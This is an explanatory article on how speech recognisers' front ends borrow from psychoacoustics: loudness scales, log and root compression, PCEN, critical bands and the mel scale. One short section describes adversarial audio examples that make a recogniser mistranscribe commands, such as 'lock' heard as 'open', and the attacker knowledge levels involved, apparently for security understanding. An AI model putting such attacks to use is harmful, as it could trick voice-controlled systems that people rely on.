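# How speech recognition imitates human hearing: loudness, audible range, masking and listening among several voices

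## How sound becomes data in a speech recogniser

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, captions and conference transcripts depend on it. Current recognisers rely mainly on a neural network. In most of them, a first stage called the front end converts the waveform into a shorter series of numbers, called features, and the network receives these instead of the recording. The engineers who designed the usual features drew on psychoacoustics, the study of how physical properties of sound relate to what people hear. Their choice raises the questions of whether a machine gains anything by imitating an ear, and what happens when the same sound affects ear and machine differently.

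### Frequency, intensity and decibels

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. Its frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz), and listeners generally hear a higher frequency as a higher pitch. In one telephone recording of the sentence "she just had a baby", the pressure wave of the last vowel repeats ten times in 38.75 milliseconds, a frequency of 258 Hz. Most natural sounds are complex waves, which are sums of simple waves of different frequencies. In speech, the relative strengths of these simple waves distinguish one vowel from another, so separating a sound into its frequencies is a good part of recognising a vowel. In the same recording, the vowel of "she" has its two lowest-frequency peaks of energy near 540 and 2,580 Hz, while the vowel of "had" has them near 930 and 1,860 Hz.

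Intensity is the power a sound carries through a given area. Audible intensities cover so wide a range that acousticians use a logarithmic unit, the decibel (dB):

difference in dB = 10 × log₁₀(I₁ / I₂)

An increase of 10 decibels (dB) means ten times the intensity, and an increase of 20 dB means a hundred times. Intensity grows with the square of pressure, so a 20 dB increase means only ten times the pressure. Decibels compare two quantities, so an absolute level needs a fixed reference. For sound pressure level (dB SPL), the reference is 20 micropascals, roughly the faintest pressure people can hear. A sound at 60 dB SPL has a thousand times that pressure and a million times the corresponding intensity.

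The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the intensity of a wanted sound with that of an unwanted one, in decibels (dB). Speech and noise are equally intense at 0 dB, and speech is a hundred times as intense as the noise at 20 dB. Intensity and SNR are physical measurements, whereas loudness is how strong a sound seems to a listener and is not proportional to intensity.

### From the eardrum to the auditory nerve

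NIDCD's *How Do We Hear?* (2015), a guide from the US institute for research on deafness, describes how the ear turns sound into an electrical signal. Sound travels down the ear canal and shakes the eardrum. Three tiny bones in the middle ear amplify the vibration and pass it to the cochlea, a fluid-filled, snail-shaped structure in the inner ear. Ripples in the fluid set off a travelling wave along the basilar membrane, an elastic partition that holds the sensory hair cells. As these cells move up and down, the fine projections on top of them bend. This opens channels in the cells, producing an electrical signal that the auditory nerve carries to the brain.

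Each hair cell along the membrane responds most strongly to a narrow range of frequencies, according to BrainFacts' *Brain Primer*. Cells near the wide end of the cochlea detect high-pitched sounds, such as an infant's cry, while cells closer to the centre of the spiral detect low ones, such as the bark of a large dog. The nerve fibres preserve this ordering, so a kind of frequency map reaches the brain.

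Engineers describe the cochlea as a long row of band-pass filters, each of which lets through frequencies near its centre and weakens the rest. Neighbouring filters overlap, so a pure tone excites several adjacent places along the cochlea. The output at each place has a slow component (the rise and fall of energy in that band) and a fast one (the individual vibrations). Speech recognisers mostly keep the slow component.

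### One word through a recogniser

Suppose someone says the word "lock", the running example in *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems. Suppose also that the word lasts exactly 250 milliseconds, which is about the average for a word in natural conversation according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

A microphone turns the changing air pressure into a changing voltage. Software picks out the stretch that contains speech, and a low-pass filter removes high frequencies that would add only noise. Sampling turns the voltage into numbers by measuring it at regular intervals. At 16,000 measurements per second, a common rate for microphone speech, a quarter-second recording of "lock" becomes 4,000 numbers. That rate can represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, because a wave needs at least two samples per cycle.

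The front end then cuts the samples into short frames, because a single spectrum of the whole word "lock" would blur the *l*, the vowel and the final *k* together. Speech holds roughly steady over 25 milliseconds, so a typical frame is that long (400 samples). A new frame starts every 10 milliseconds (160 samples), so each frame shares more than half its length with the next, and "lock" yields about 25 frames. The front end fades each frame towards zero at both ends, since an abrupt cut would smear false frequencies across the spectrum (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026, *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*). Without overlap, sound at the faded edges would contribute little to the spectra.

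For each frame the discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency is present:

X[k] = Σ w[n] · x[n] · e^(−j2πkn/N), summed over n = 0 … N−1

Here x[n] is the n-th sample of the frame, w[n] the fading weight, N the number of samples and j the square root of −1. The exponential is a reference wave that completes k cycles within the frame. The products add up if the frame contains that frequency and largely cancel otherwise. The front end keeps the size of X[k] and usually drops its phase, which is each wave's position in its cycle. With 400 samples at this rate, the reference frequencies are 40 Hz apart, which gives 201 magnitudes from 0 to 8,000 Hz. A longer frame would separate closer frequencies but blur faster changes.

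Spectra placed side by side in time order form a spectrogram, a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Most recognisers reduce this grid by adding up the energy in a few dozen frequency bands and taking the logarithm of each sum, which gives a log-mel spectrogram. The bands follow the mel scale of judged pitch, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. With 80 bands, "lock" becomes a grid of 80 by 25, or 2,000 numbers.

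This recipe is decades old and still in use. *FireRedASR2S* (2026) describes an industrial recogniser trained on about 200,000 hours of audio. Its input is 80 log-mel values for each 25-millisecond frame, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds. *VISAI OpenSpeech* (November 2026) reports the same number of values, frame length and frame interval. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) reports that the speech encoder of Google's Gemma 4 also starts from log-mel features, computed from audio sampled 16,000 times a second. Jurafsky and Martin describe one exception, HuBERT, whose first layers take the raw waveform and learn a replacement for the spectrum.

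The network shortens the series again. VISAI OpenSpeech merges eight frames into one, so a 250-millisecond word occupies about three steps. Some models assign a letter or a blank to every step. Software then merges repeated letters before deleting the blanks, so "l l o o – c k k" becomes "lock". A blank between double letters prevents them from being merged; Jurafsky and Martin show that without it "dinner" would become "diner". Other models write the text one letter or word fragment at a time, basing each on the audio and the text so far.

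In either case the network produces probabilities. In an example from Abdullah and colleagues, "lock" gets 90%, "look" 7% and "lokk" 3%. A search procedure then compares whole candidate transcripts, often with help from a separate language model. The final text therefore reflects what people are likely to say as well as what the microphone picked up, so a recogniser's test score does not depend on its front end alone.

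### Counting errors

The usual score is the word error rate (WER). Software aligns the transcript with the words actually spoken and counts the fewest changes that turn one into the other:

WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words actually spoken

If someone says "please lock the front door" and the recogniser returns "please look the door", it has made one substitution and one deletion in five words, a word error rate of 40%. Jurafsky and Martin give a harder example from a recorded telephone call, with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against 13 spoken words, or 76.9%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. A recogniser that turns the single word "lock" into "look at" scores 200%.

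The same source gives rough word error rates for strong systems of 2023 and 2024. For English, they range from 1.4% on clearly recorded audiobooks to 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Rates are higher for languages with less training material, such as Swahili at 51.2%. The measure treats all words alike, so mistaking "lock" for "unlock" counts the same as mistaking "a" for "the". This is a real weakness when the transcript is used to control a door.

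### What the front end takes from hearing

Abdullah and colleagues write that voice systems capture how the human auditory system works, "albeit coarsely". They say that perceived loudness varies non-linearly with intensity and that people hear only between 20 Hz and 20 kHz. They add that the brain understands speech in noise, or while others are talking, by using visual cues, differences in pitch and intensity, both ears, context and memory.

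That list omits masking, in which one sound makes another harder or impossible to hear. The closest item in the survey is "binaural unmasking", the gain in audibility from using two ears instead of one. Masking belongs on the list because Dai, Teng and colleagues (2016), in *An Adaptive Psychoacoustic Model for Automatic Speech Recognition*, name it as a main subject of psychoacoustics, alongside loudness and the response to different frequencies, and they built it into a recogniser. Adding it gives four facts of hearing: non-linear loudness, a limited frequency range, masking, and the ability to follow one voice among several. McDermott (2018), in *Audition*, stresses that hearing several sources at once is ordinary, since the ear seldom receives one source alone and the brain has to recover each source from a mixture.

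Why copy any of this? Engineers have had three distinct reasons, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One reason to imitate hearing is to discard sound that carries no speech information. People shape their speech for listeners, so a difference that no ear can detect cannot separate one word from another, and a front end can safely drop it. This is a good argument, but a particular formula may still drop sound that the ear keeps. The ear also keeps details that may not help transcription, such as who is speaking and in what sort of room. Phase is a doubtful case because most front ends discard it, but Dai and colleagues point out that it can hold useful information about speech.

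Researchers also hoped that features modelled on the ear would make recognisers as robust to noise as human listeners. Dai and colleagues reported that small-vocabulary recognisers of their time got over 95% of words correct when the signal-to-noise ratio was above 20 dB, but that accuracy could fall below 50% at 0 dB, where human listeners cope far better. Ear-like features would not necessarily close this gap, because listeners in noise are also helped by context and memory, which rearranging frequency bands does not supply.

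The log-mel spectrogram also reduces computation. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) describe it as a convenient and fast step, since waveforms make very long inputs, at 16,000 samples per second. The saving comes almost entirely from the shorter sequence. Our word went from 4,000 samples to 2,000 feature values, which only halves the amount of data, but the network now has to relate 25 steps to one another instead of 4,000. Any compact summary would bring a similar saving, whether or not it imitated the ear.

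The formulas are also only rough copies of human hearing. People wrote them by hand to approximate a few of its measured properties, not to model the whole auditory system. Even models built to simulate the ear are heavily simplified. *Intrinsic Noise Improves Speech Recognition in a Computational Model* uses 30 non-overlapping filters to represent more than 3,000 inner hair cells. The model in *Exploring neural oscillations during speech perception via surrogate gradient spiking neural networks* starts with 80 mel bands and a trainable layer. The paper calls this stage a "rough analog" of the cochlea and does not claim to model hair cells directly. Timing also differs. The review *Signal processing and stimulation potential within the ascending auditory pathway* reports that electrical changes in the cochlea follow the onset of a sound within microseconds. A standard front end produces one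 set of values every 10 milliseconds.

### Adversarial examples

Where a speech recogniser processes sound differently from human hearing, it can transcribe a recording differently from a person. An attacker can exploit this with an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says the alteration is often very small and lists speech recognition among the technologies affected. For audio, an output is wrong if it differs from what a person would transcribe. An attack is untargeted if any error will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "lock" transcribed as "open". Abdullah and colleagues expect that to be harder than getting "lock" transcribed as "clock".

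Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its internal parameters. According to NIST, researchers study this case mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, like anyone outside the company that runs a commercial voice assistant. Gray-box attacks fall between the two.

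Abdullah and colleagues observe that image classifiers almost always take raw pixels, while speech systems often have a front end that extracts features human experts fixed in advance. An attack that exploits the mismatch between those features and human hearing depends less on the details of any one network, so the attacker needs to know less about it. By contrast, recordings computed to fool one network almost never fooled a second one in the survey's own tests.

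## Loudness and the compression of energy

A weak consonant can have several hundred times less energy than a strong vowel, but it does not sound several hundred times fainter. Front ends shrink such differences by replacing each energy value with its logarithm or one of its roots. Hearing compresses energy in a similar way, which is the usual justification for this step, but loudness experiments do not support a logarithmic curve, the most common choice.

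### Matching tones by ear

Loudness exists only in a listener's judgement, so no microphone can measure it. For *Loudness, Its Definition, Measurement and Calculation*, Fletcher and Munson (1933) therefore asked eleven observers to compare tones in a soundproof booth at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The observers heard a test tone for one second and then a 1,000 Hz reference tone for one second. After hearing the pair twice, each observer pressed a switch to show which tone was louder, with no ties allowed. The experimenters varied the levels in random order and took the median judgement as the point of equal loudness. Each match rests on 297 judgements, with a probable error of 1 to 2 dB. To limit fatigue, nobody judged for more than five minutes at a stretch or more than 150 times a day.

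The loudness level of a sound, measured in phons, is the level in dB SPL of a 1,000 Hz reference tone that sounds equally loud. For example, any sound as loud as a 1,000 Hz tone at 50 dB SPL has a loudness level of 50 phons. An equal-loudness contour is a line through all the combinations of frequency and level that have the same loudness level.

The contours are far from flat at low frequencies. Fletcher and Munson gave the example of a dynamo's hum, which had a 60 Hz component at 50 dB and a 1,200 Hz component at 25 dB. The 60 Hz component was about 300 times as intense, but its loudness level was only 3 phons, compared with 25 for the 1,200 Hz component. Between 300 and 4,000 Hz, decibels and phons roughly agree over much of the practical range.

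The current reference is ISO's *Acoustics — Normal equal-loudness-level contours* (2023), the third edition of ISO 226. It covers steady pure tones from a source directly in front of the listener, so it does not directly give the loudness of speech. According to Suzuki, Takeshima and Kurakata (2024), in *Revision of ISO 226 "Normal Equal-Loudness-Level Contours" from 2003 to 2023 edition*, researchers reported significant errors in the older standard in 1985, and correcting them took 18 years. *Equal-loudness-level contours for pure tones* combined 12 newer studies. The new contours were broadly similar to those of 1933 at middle frequencies, up to 60 phons. The 2023 edition changed the curves by at most 0.6 dB.

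### Do higher frequencies sound louder?

Human hearing is most sensitive at roughly 2,000 to 5,000 Hz, largely because the ear canal and middle ear pass those frequencies especially well. A 3,000 Hz tone sounds louder than a bass tone of the same intensity, but a 12,000 Hz tone needs more intensity than a 3,000 Hz tone to sound equally loud. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) write in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* that people "tend to perceive higher frequencies as louder", which is therefore wrong as a general rule.

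The Harvard psychologist Stevens, in *Calculating the Perceived Level of Light and Sound*, placed the ear's most sensitive region near 3,150 Hz. By his figures, a narrow band of noise there sounds as loud at 32 dB SPL as a 1,000 Hz tone does at 40 dB. This 8 dB advantage is small compared with the 47 dB deficit in Fletcher and Munson's example of a faint hum at 60 Hz.

### Phons, sones and the power law

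Phon values rank sounds by loudness but do not measure how much louder one sound is than another. Engineers at first expected decibels to measure this. Stevens recalled, however, that anyone who listened found a sound 100 dB above threshold to be far more than twice as loud as one 50 dB above it. It should have been exactly twice as loud according to Gustav Fechner's nineteenth-century conjecture that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

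Fletcher and Munson built a better scale by assuming that the loudnesses of two tones add if the tones are far enough apart in frequency to excite different parts of the cochlea. Two equally loud tones should then be twice as loud together as either is alone, so a reference tone that sounds as loud as the pair is at the level where loudness has doubled. Repeating the step from that level gives the next doubling. They obtained a second set of doublings by comparing listening with one ear and with two, and checked the scale further using tones with ten components. On the resulting scale, the loudness of a 1,000 Hz tone roughly doubles with every 10 dB, from 1,640 units at 46 dB to 3,310 at 56 dB, 6,420 at 66 dB and 12,400 at 76 dB.

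Stevens later asked people for numbers outright. In experiments of 1953 they heard tones at various levels and gave each a number in proportion to how loud it seemed. The answers followed a power law:

loudness = k × intensity^a

Here k is a constant that depends on the units, and the exponent a came out near one third. Since intensity grows with the square of pressure, this is the same as a power of two thirds for pressure. Stevens also named the unit of loudness, the sone. One sone is the loudness of a 1,000 Hz tone at 40 dB SPL, and the usual conversion is

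sones = 2^((phons − 40) / 10)

A sound at 60 phons is two steps of 10 above 40, so its loudness is 2² = 4 sones. At 70 phons it is 8 sones.

The formula works well at moderate and high levels, but at lower levels loudness falls faster than it predicts. At 21 phons, the formula gives about 0.27 sones, whereas the 1933 scale implies about 0.11.

The exponent is best taken as a good average. Early attempts to have listeners judge "half as loud" disagreed badly. Fletcher and Munson's scale puts half the loudness of an 80 dB tone at 71 dB, while the listeners of Laird, Taylor and Wille put it at 60 dB. Ham and Parkinson got results close to Fletcher and Munson's. By the time of his lecture, Stevens had much more data, including experiments in which people matched loudness to brightness and other sensations, and the power law fit them well. He still noted that loudness departs slightly from the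 law at 1,000 Hz and significantly for broadband noise.

### Eight times or ten?

Abdullah and colleagues, in their survey of attacks, state that doubling the perceived intensity of a sound takes eight times the actual intensity. The power law makes this easy to check. If loudness is to double, the intensity must rise by a factor R for which R^a = 2, so

R = 2^(1/a)

If loudness grows as the cube root of intensity, doubling it requires R = 2³ = 8 times the intensity, an increase of 9 dB. With an exponent of 0.3, the other common figure, R is about 10, an increase of 10 dB. Ten is the conventional value, and the sone formula matches it by doubling loudness with every 10 dB, which implies an exponent of log₁₀ 2, or 0.301. The two results differ by one decibel, which is within the error of a single match in the 1933 experiments. The choice of exponent can matter more than that, since the 0.25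 used at 1,000 Hz in the 2003 edition of ISO 226 would make R 16. The 2023 edition uses 0.30.

The survey also says the logarithm in the front end reproduces the "logarithmic perception" of human hearing. That cannot be exactly true if the rule of eight is, because the rule fits Stevens's law and not Fechner's logarithmic one. Under a logarithmic law, no fixed increase in intensity doubles loudness. Doubling it from 20 to 40 dB would take a hundredfold increase, while doubling it from 50 to 100 dB would take a hundred-thousandfold increase.

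### Compression inside the cochlea

Much of the ear's compression happens in the cochlea, before any signal reaches the brain. Inner hair cells supply most of the signal in the auditory nerve, while outer hair cells amplify the vibration of the basilar membrane around them by lengthening and shortening in time with the sound. They amplify faint sounds greatly and loud ones hardly at all, so over a wide range the membrane's movement grows much more slowly than the sound does. Damage to the outer hair cells removes part of this compression. Many people with such damage cannot hear faint sounds but hear strong ones almost as loudly as anyone else, so their sense of loudness grows abnormally fast as sounds get stronger.

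This compression acts separately at each place along the membrane, so the loudness of two tones heard together depends on how far apart they are in frequency. Fletcher and Munson combined pairs of tones, each at 63 phons. Adding their energies would predict 66 phons, but tones 100 Hz apart gave 68 and tones an octave apart gave 71. Sounds that share a place are combined before compression, while sounds at separate places are compressed first and then combined. A front end follows the same order when it sums the energy within each frequency band and then compresses each band separately.

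### Pre-emphasis and perceptual linear prediction

The simplest imitation of the equal-loudness contours is pre-emphasis, a filter that subtracts from each sample a large fraction of the sample before it:

y[n] = x[n] − 0.97 · x[n−1]

Pre-emphasis nearly cancels slow variations and preserves fast ones. Over most of the range, the filter adds about 6 dB for each doubling of frequency. Hermansky and Pavel (1995) describe this in *Psychophysics of Speech Engineering Systems* as an approximation to the ear's greater sensitivity at 2,000 to 4,000 Hz. The approximation is crude, because at 16,000 samples per second the filter still boosts 8,000 Hz by 3 dB more than 4,000 Hz, although the ear's sensitivity drops over that octave. Pre-emphasis also offsets the natural decline of speech energy towards high frequencies, which would be reason enough to use it even if ears were equally sensitive at all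 frequencies.

Perceptual linear prediction (PLP), which Hynek Hermansky developed in the 1980s and described in full in 1990, is a much more deliberate imitation. Hermansky, Morgan and Kohn (1995), in *Auditory model for parametrization of speech*, a patent for an extension of the method, set out its steps for speech sampled 10,000 times a second:

1. The front end computes the energy at each frequency for every 20-millisecond frame.
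2. It rearranges the frequencies on the Bark scale, whose steps follow the ear's critical bands (the ranges within which the ear combines energy). It then sums the energy under broad, lopsided curves. Eighteen values cover the range up to 5,000 Hz.
3. It weights these values by a fixed equal-loudness curve for a level of about 40 dB. The curve rises by 12 dB per octave up to 400 Hz, stays flat to 1,200 Hz, rises by 6 dB per octave to 3,100 Hz and is flat beyond. For recordings with a wider range, the inventors suggest a steep fall above 5,000 Hz.
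4. It takes the cube root of each value, following the power law.
5. It fits a smooth curve, called an all-pole model, to the result. An inverse Fourier transform and a set of linear equations yield five coefficients, enough for a curve with at most two peaks.
6. It converts the coefficients into the cepstral form that recognisers of the time expected, a compact description of the logarithm of the curve.

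Ordinary linear prediction fits a similar curve, but directly to the physical spectrum. Hermansky, Tsuga and colleagues (1986), in *Perceptually based processing in automatic speech recognition*, compared the two methods on three speakers, two men and a woman. For each pair of speakers, they divided the average distance between different vowels by the average distance between two versions of the same vowel. A ratio of 1 means that two people's versions of the same vowel are, on average, as far apart as two different vowels. Between the men, ordinary linear prediction scored 2.72 and PLP 5.94. Between each man and the woman, ordinary linear prediction scored 1.12 and 1.09, compared with 2.25 and 2.45 for PLP.

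The team then tested a recogniser on a vocabulary of 36 letters, digits and similar words, using one speaker's recordings as the patterns for recognising another's. PLP did better in every comparison, most clearly when one speaker was a man and the other a woman. When the same man supplied both the patterns and the test words, the two methods did about equally well.

This was a real gain, though on only three voices. It is hard to attribute to loudness because the experiment changed the frequency scale, the weighting, the compression and the number of coefficients at once. Hermansky and Pavel later showed that accuracy across speakers was highest with the two-peak curve and lower with more detailed ones. This suggests that the gain came from the final smoothing, which removes details peculiar to a speaker's vocal tract. The loudness steps may have helped indirectly, since according to the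 patent they even out the spectrum so that a curve with few coefficients can fit it.

There were also engineering reasons to use the cube root. Hermansky and Pavel cite one experiment in which it gave the best quality of resynthesised speech, and another in which it made the fitted curve least sensitive to the fine structure of a voice. They do not consider resemblance to the ear a merit in itself, and warn that most auditory models bring no significant engineering advantage and some do clearly worse.

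The patent's inventors describe plain PLP as sensitive to steady distortions, such as those of a telephone line, and they added a filter to the method for that reason. ISIP's lecture notes, *Perceptual Linear Prediction*, therefore need correcting where they credit PLP with greater robustness to changes of channel and microphone.

### Logarithm or root?

*Learnable Nonlinear Compression for Robust Speaker Verification* (2022) names the cube root and the much flatter 1/15 power as two popular roots in speech front ends. The 1/15 power comes from a feature set called power-normalised coefficients. The table shows how each of the candidate curves changes the same rise in energy.

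| Rise in energy | Cube root | 1/15 power | log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.2-fold | +1 |
| 1,000-fold | 10-fold | about 1.6-fold | +3 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 100-fold | 2.5-fold | +6 |

Taking a root of two energies shrinks the ratio between them, while taking the logarithm turns that ratio into a difference. As the exponent r shrinks towards zero, (E^r − 1)/r approaches the natural logarithm of the energy E, so a 1/15 power behaves much like a logarithm over ordinary energies. The power stays finite at zero energy, where the logarithm goes to minus infinity.

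The difference between a logarithm and a cube root becomes serious near silence. Suppose the background energy in one band drifts from 0.000000001 to 0.000001, in arbitrary units, while a word raises the energy in another band from 1 to 1,000. Both energies rise a thousandfold, which adds 3 to their base-10 logarithms. Under a cube root, the drift raises the feature from 0.001 to 0.01, while the word raises it from 1 to 10, a change a thousand times larger. A network that receives logarithms must learn from its training data that changes like the drift, which a person would probably not hear, usually mean nothing.

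If a band contains exactly zero energy, as in digital silence, the logarithm of that energy is minus infinity. Front ends avoid this by flooring. Some replace every value below a chosen minimum with that minimum, and others add a small constant to every value before taking the logarithm. With a constant of 0.000001, the drift in the example adds 0.3 instead of 3, and the word still adds 3. A minimum of 0.000001 would remove the drift altogether.

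A floor is an absolute value, but recording levels vary. If someone records the same speech 30 dB more quietly, all its energies fall by a factor of a thousand, and weak consonants that were above the floor may fall below it. *Learnable Nonlinear Compression for Robust Speaker Verification* describes the same problem more generally, calling the effects of the added constant unpredictable across inputs.

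The same problem arises in speech enhancement, which cleans up recordings for listeners. *A consolidated view of loss functions for supervised deep learning-based speech enhancement* (2020) reports that a logarithmic measure of error gives large penalties for low-energy parts of the spectrum that matter little to listeners, and that limiting the logarithm only partly solves this. A common alternative in speech enhancement is to raise magnitudes to the power of 0.3, which is equivalent to raising energy to the power of 0.15 and compresses more strongly than Stevens's law.

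All this might seem to settle the matter for roots, and as a description of loudness it nearly does. Recognisers have a use for the logarithm, however, that has nothing to do with loudness. If a microphone or a telephone line multiplies the energy in a band by a fixed factor g, then

log(g · E) = log g + log E

A logarithm turns a fixed distortion in a band into an added constant, which the front end can remove by subtracting the band's average over the recording. Under a cube root, the same distortion multiplies every value, so subtraction leaves some of it behind. The choice of root depends on how noisy the speech is. According to *Learnable Nonlinear Compression for Robust Speaker Verification*, stronger compression can improve recognition in white noise, while cleaner speech may need a milder curve.

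### Per-channel energy normalisation

A fixed curve treats a given energy the same way whatever came before it. Per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), from *Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting* (2016), instead judges each band against its own recent past. In effect it is an automatic volume control for every band. It begins with a running average M of the band's energy E:

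M(t, f) = (1 − s) · M(t−1, f) + s · E(t, f)

Here t is the frame, f the band and s a small number that sets how quickly the average follows the sound. The feature is then

PCEN(t, f) = ( E(t, f) / (ε + M(t, f))^α + δ )^r − δ^r

The division is the gain control, which is strong when α is near 1 and effectively off when α is near 0. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The rest of the formula compresses the result with a root r, and the offset δ flattens the curve for small values. Subtracting δ^r makes the feature zero when the energy is zero.

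With α = 1, δ = 2, r = 1/2, s = 1/40 and ε ignored, a band with a steady energy of 1 has an average of 1, so the feature is √3 − √2, or about 0.32. If the energy jumps to 10, the average rises only to 1.2 in the first frame, and the feature rises to 1.77. If the energy stays at 10, the average gradually approaches 10 and the feature falls. With a frame every 10 milliseconds, the feature is down to 0.45 after 0.4 seconds and 0.34 after one second, whereas the base-10 logarithm of the energy would rise from 0 to 1 and stay there.

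The same arithmetic explains why PCEN depends so little on how loud a recording is. If all the energies are a thousand times larger, the average is too, so with α = 1 the ratio does not change. With α = 0.98 it rises by a factor of 1,000^0.02, or 1.15. This holds only while the energies are well above ε. In a very faint recording, ε dominates the denominator, so the gain control weakens and the features shrink towards zero, which brings back a little of the dependence on level.

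*Robust sound event detection in bioacoustic sensor networks* (2019) distinguishes gain control, which suppresses steady background noise, from root compression, which evens out the loudness of foreground sounds. *Parameterized Channel Normalization for Far-field Deep Speaker Verification* (2021) presents the formula as a way to handle both the logarithm's failure at zero and changes in speakers' loudness. The method also sharpens the beginnings of sounds, which helps in echoing rooms because they arrive before the echoes.

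PCEN is still in use. *EdgeSpot* (2026), a small keyword-detection model, puts a PCEN layer before its network, and adding that layer alone improved its results on speech from a collection it wasn't trained on. *EdgeSpot* learns α, δ, r and s during training and fixes only ε in advance.

PCEN imitates hearing only loosely. The ear adapts to continuing sounds, but a listener beside a loud machine does not find it nearly silent after one second.

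### The missing playback level

Samples in a sound file are numbers without a physical unit. Unless somebody has calibrated the equipment, it is impossible to tell from the file whether the original sound reached the microphone at 40 or 80 dB SPL, or how loudly it will be played back. Most front ends do not estimate these levels. The loudness a person hears depends on the sound's physical level, and the effect of level varies with frequency.

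Fletcher and Munson's dynamo hum shows how large the effect can be. When they amplified the hum by 30 dB, the 1,200 Hz component rose by 30 phons, from 25 to 55. The 60 Hz component rose by 66 phons, from 3 to 69, and went from barely audible to one of the strongest parts of the sound. The loudness level of the whole hum rose from 40 to 79 phons, which made it about sixteen times as loud on their scale. For the same amplification, a log-mel front end adds the same constant to every band except those near the floor. PLP applies the same 40 dB equal-loudness curve before and after amplification, although the true contour for the amplified hum is much flatter at low frequencies.

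Ignoring the overall sound level is mostly an advantage for transcription. Turning up the volume does not change which words someone said, and a recogniser that responded to level as an ear does would have more variation to learn. Predicting what a person will hear, however, requires knowing the playback level. A faint sound in a recording may be inaudible at one volume setting and obvious at another, while the recogniser receives practically the same features.

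## Frequency resolution and the mel filter bank

A front end compresses the energy in each frequency band separately, so its designers must choose the number and width of the bands. They usually follow the mel scale, which comes from experiments in which listeners judged pitch. Hearing researchers have criticised those experiments for decades.

### Place and frequency in the cochlea

The basilar membrane gradually becomes narrower, thicker and stiffer from the centre of the cochlea's spiral to the wide end. These changes produce the cochlea's frequency map, according to *Postnatal structural development of mammalian Basilar Membrane*.

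Between about 400 and 7,000 Hz, equal distances along the membrane correspond roughly to equal ratios of frequency. The stretch for 500 to 1,000 Hz is about as long as the stretch for 3,000 to 6,000 Hz, though the higher range covers six times as many hertz. Two tones 100 Hz apart therefore excite well-separated places if both are low, and almost the same place if both are high.

The ear has finer resolution at low frequencies only when filter width is measured in hertz. *The cochlear ear horn*, which models how the cochlea's shape affects its response, predicts that tuning becomes broader towards the low-frequency end. The ear's filter near 100 Hz is about three times as wide, relative to its centre frequency, as the one near 4,000 Hz.

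### Critical bands and the Bark scale

Harvey Fletcher, who had measured loudness with Munson, estimated the width of the ear's filters in a 1940 experiment in which listeners tried to detect a tone at the centre of a band of noise. As the band grew wider, with the noise power per hertz held constant, the tone had to be stronger to remain audible. Beyond a certain width, called the critical band, widening the band further made no difference. Carlyon (1995), in *Fletcher and the power spectrum model of hearing*, concludes that only the noise close to the tone's frequency masks it.

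Fletcher also had a shortcut, which used a single broad noise. If the ear detects a tone once its power P reaches a fixed multiple K of the noise power inside the critical band, then

P = K × N₀ × W

where N₀ is the noise power per hertz and W the width of the band. Fletcher took K to be 1. Suppose a tone becomes audible at 63 times the noise power per hertz. The critical band is then 63 Hz wide by Fletcher's assumption, but about 158 Hz wide if K is 0.4, which is closer to later measurements. Patterson (1995), in *The auditory filterbank*, credits Fletcher with identifying everything such a model needs: the shape of the filters, their width, their spacing and a rule for detection.

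Eberhard Zwicker and Richard Feldtkeller found a similar limit in 1955 by measuring loudness. They widened a band of noise while holding its total intensity constant. Loudness hardly changed until the noise filled a critical band, then increased. This fits with the cochlea compressing the response at each place separately. Two tones moved apart in frequency behave in much the same way. Hubner and Ellermeier (1993) put the width of a critical band at roughly one eighth of its centre frequency, and attribute departures from this pattern to the lower tone partly masking the higher one.

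In 1961 Zwicker divided the audible range into 24 adjacent critical bands and numbered them. The unit of this scale is the Bark, named after the acoustician Heinrich Barkhausen. The scale is nearly linear below 500 Hz and nearly logarithmic above.

Greenwood (2009), in a message to a mailing list for hearing researchers, traced the curve behind the Bark scale to much older data on the smallest change in frequency that listeners notice, rather than directly to critical-band measurements. Two groups had turned those data into maps of the cochlea in the 1930s. Feldtkeller and Zwicker drew a curve that compromised between the slopes of the two maps, and Zwicker later flattened it at low frequencies. According to Greenwood, the result fits Zwicker's measurements of critical bands only between about 500 and 3,000 Hz.

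### Equivalent rectangular bandwidth

A listener trying to hear a tone beside a band of noise can use a filter centred slightly farther from the noise than the tone is, which lets less noise through. Experiments with noise on one side can therefore make the ear's filters look sharper than they are. In *Psychoacoustics*, Moore describes a method developed by Patterson that limits this problem. Listeners detect a tone in the middle of a gap in the noise, so shifting the filter to either side lets in more noise from that side. The experimenter widens the gap step by step and records the faintest audible tone each time. How quickly this threshold falls shows how much noise each part of the filter let through, and so gives the filter's shape. Near 1,000 Hz, the filter has a rounded top and steep sides.

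To reduce such a shape to one number, researchers use the equivalent rectangular bandwidth (ERB). This is the width of an imaginary rectangular filter that has the same peak and lets through the same total power from white noise, which has equal power at every frequency. For young listeners with normal hearing at moderate levels, Moore gives

ERB = 24.7 × (0.00437 f + 1)

with both the ERB and the centre frequency f in hertz. At 1,000 Hz the formula gives about 133 Hz. Counting off frequency in steps of one ERB produces another scale:

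ERB number = 21.4 × log₁₀(0.00437 f + 1)

On this scale the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz spans about 33 steps.

### The mel experiments

The mel scale measures judged pitch, not the ability to separate sounds. Stevens, John Volkmann and Edwin Newman introduced it in 1937 and took its name from "melody". They asked five listeners to adjust one tone until it sounded half as high in pitch as another. In the same mailing-list discussion, Warren (2009) notes that one of the five, a trained musician, could not ignore octaves and other musical intervals during the task.

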